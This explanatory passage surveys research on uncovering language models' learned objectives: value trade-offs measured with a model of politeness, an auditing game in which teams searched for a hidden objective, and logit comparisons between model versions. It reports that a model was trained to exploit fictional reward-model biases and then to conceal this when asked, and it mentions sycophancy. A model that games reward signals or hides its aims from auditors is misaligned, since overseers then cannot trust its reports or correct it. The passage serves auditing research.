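Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the versions for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic sentences while others gave large rewards for harmless ones. This variety is a weakness for explaining the model, because training used only one reward and the data don't show which version is closest to it. The researchers see the variety as a strength because it offers several plausible interpretations.

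### Measuring trade-offs with a model of politeness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, choose the parts themselves, so none are unlabelled. They use a psychological model of how people balance honesty and kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

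The psychological model assumes that each phrase has a value

$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}},$$

where the three terms stand for informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and giving a certain impression of the speaker's own priorities. The speaker chooses phrases with higher values more often. Murthy and colleagues find the weights $\omega$ that best fit a language model's choices, along with a number between 0 and 1 for how far the speaker wants to seem informative and not just kind.

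The method needs only multiple-choice answers, so it works on closed models. In tests of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a little reasoning before answering raised the last number by about 0.23. When a prompt told the models to make people feel good, they put a lot of weight on giving the right impression and little on informing or pleasing the listener. The researchers had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

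They also followed eight combinations of starting model, preference data and training method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the preference data did. As with the robot's adviser, the finished model's choices reflect its behaviour before training as well as its reward. An explainer who wants to know what the reward favoured should therefore look at how the weights changed during training as well as at the final weights.

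The labels make the results easy to read, but they come from a theory of human speech. Murthy and colleagues caution that other goals may describe language models better, and that the psychological model covers only this narrow kind of conversation. If a language model had learned to use short phrases, for instance, the method could describe that tendency only in terms of honesty and kindness.

### A game of finding a hidden objective

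The methods above start with some idea of what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could find a model's objective without being told anything about it. They trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these biases. It also began to exploit some that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

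Further training taught the model to hide that it was exploiting the biases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the model would not admit to it when asked directly. Asking may be unreliable even if a model isn't hiding anything. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3, which other researchers used for a public copy of the experiment, was unreliable at describing itself both before and after it received the hidden objective. It may be unable to report its objective.

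Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the original model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders, and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

This suggests that access to weights and training data can partly make up for a hidden reward, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. The data may have made the game easier than a real audit, since they contained documents that described the biases. A model that learned an unwanted behavior from an ordinary reward model might have no such documents in its training data. The teams also recovered the model's learned goal rather than its training reward. The biases were fictional, so studying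 real reward models would not have revealed them.

Artificial test models can also lack the behaviour that auditors are supposed to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 models from AuditBench, a collection built for such tests. Only 7 showed their documented behaviour both on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other 6, that may not be a failure of the auditing method.

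### Comparing two versions of the model

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found traces of the same objective in the public copy without reading its training data or asking it about the biases. Their method compares logits, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model and the retrained one on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 ordinary web pages.
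2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the two versions.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the most frequent.

For any given text, the change in a token's logit equals the token's log probability ratio from the reward formula, plus a constant. Kocher and colleagues use this change only to find out which subjects the training affected, not as a reward.

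The most frequent tokens included several forms of "AI", which fits the general theme of the objective. "Chocolate", the names of chemical elements and the name of the programming language Kotlin were also near the top, and all of these match biases on the list. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Other texts produced further matches. Spanish text produced words for colours, which match a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers, and a set of maths problems produced tokens related to a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

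These results show that a hidden objective can leave traces even in unrelated text. However, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" and "Kotlin" would know which topics to investigate, but would still have to discover that the model adds chocolate to recipes, and that it does so to get higher scores from reward models. In a separate test on models trained on narrower subjects, an AI agent that could question both versions of a model described the training more accurately when it also had the list of tokens.

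The method needs the logits of both versions of a model, but not the weights. For a closed model, an outside auditor would have to get the logits from the developer.
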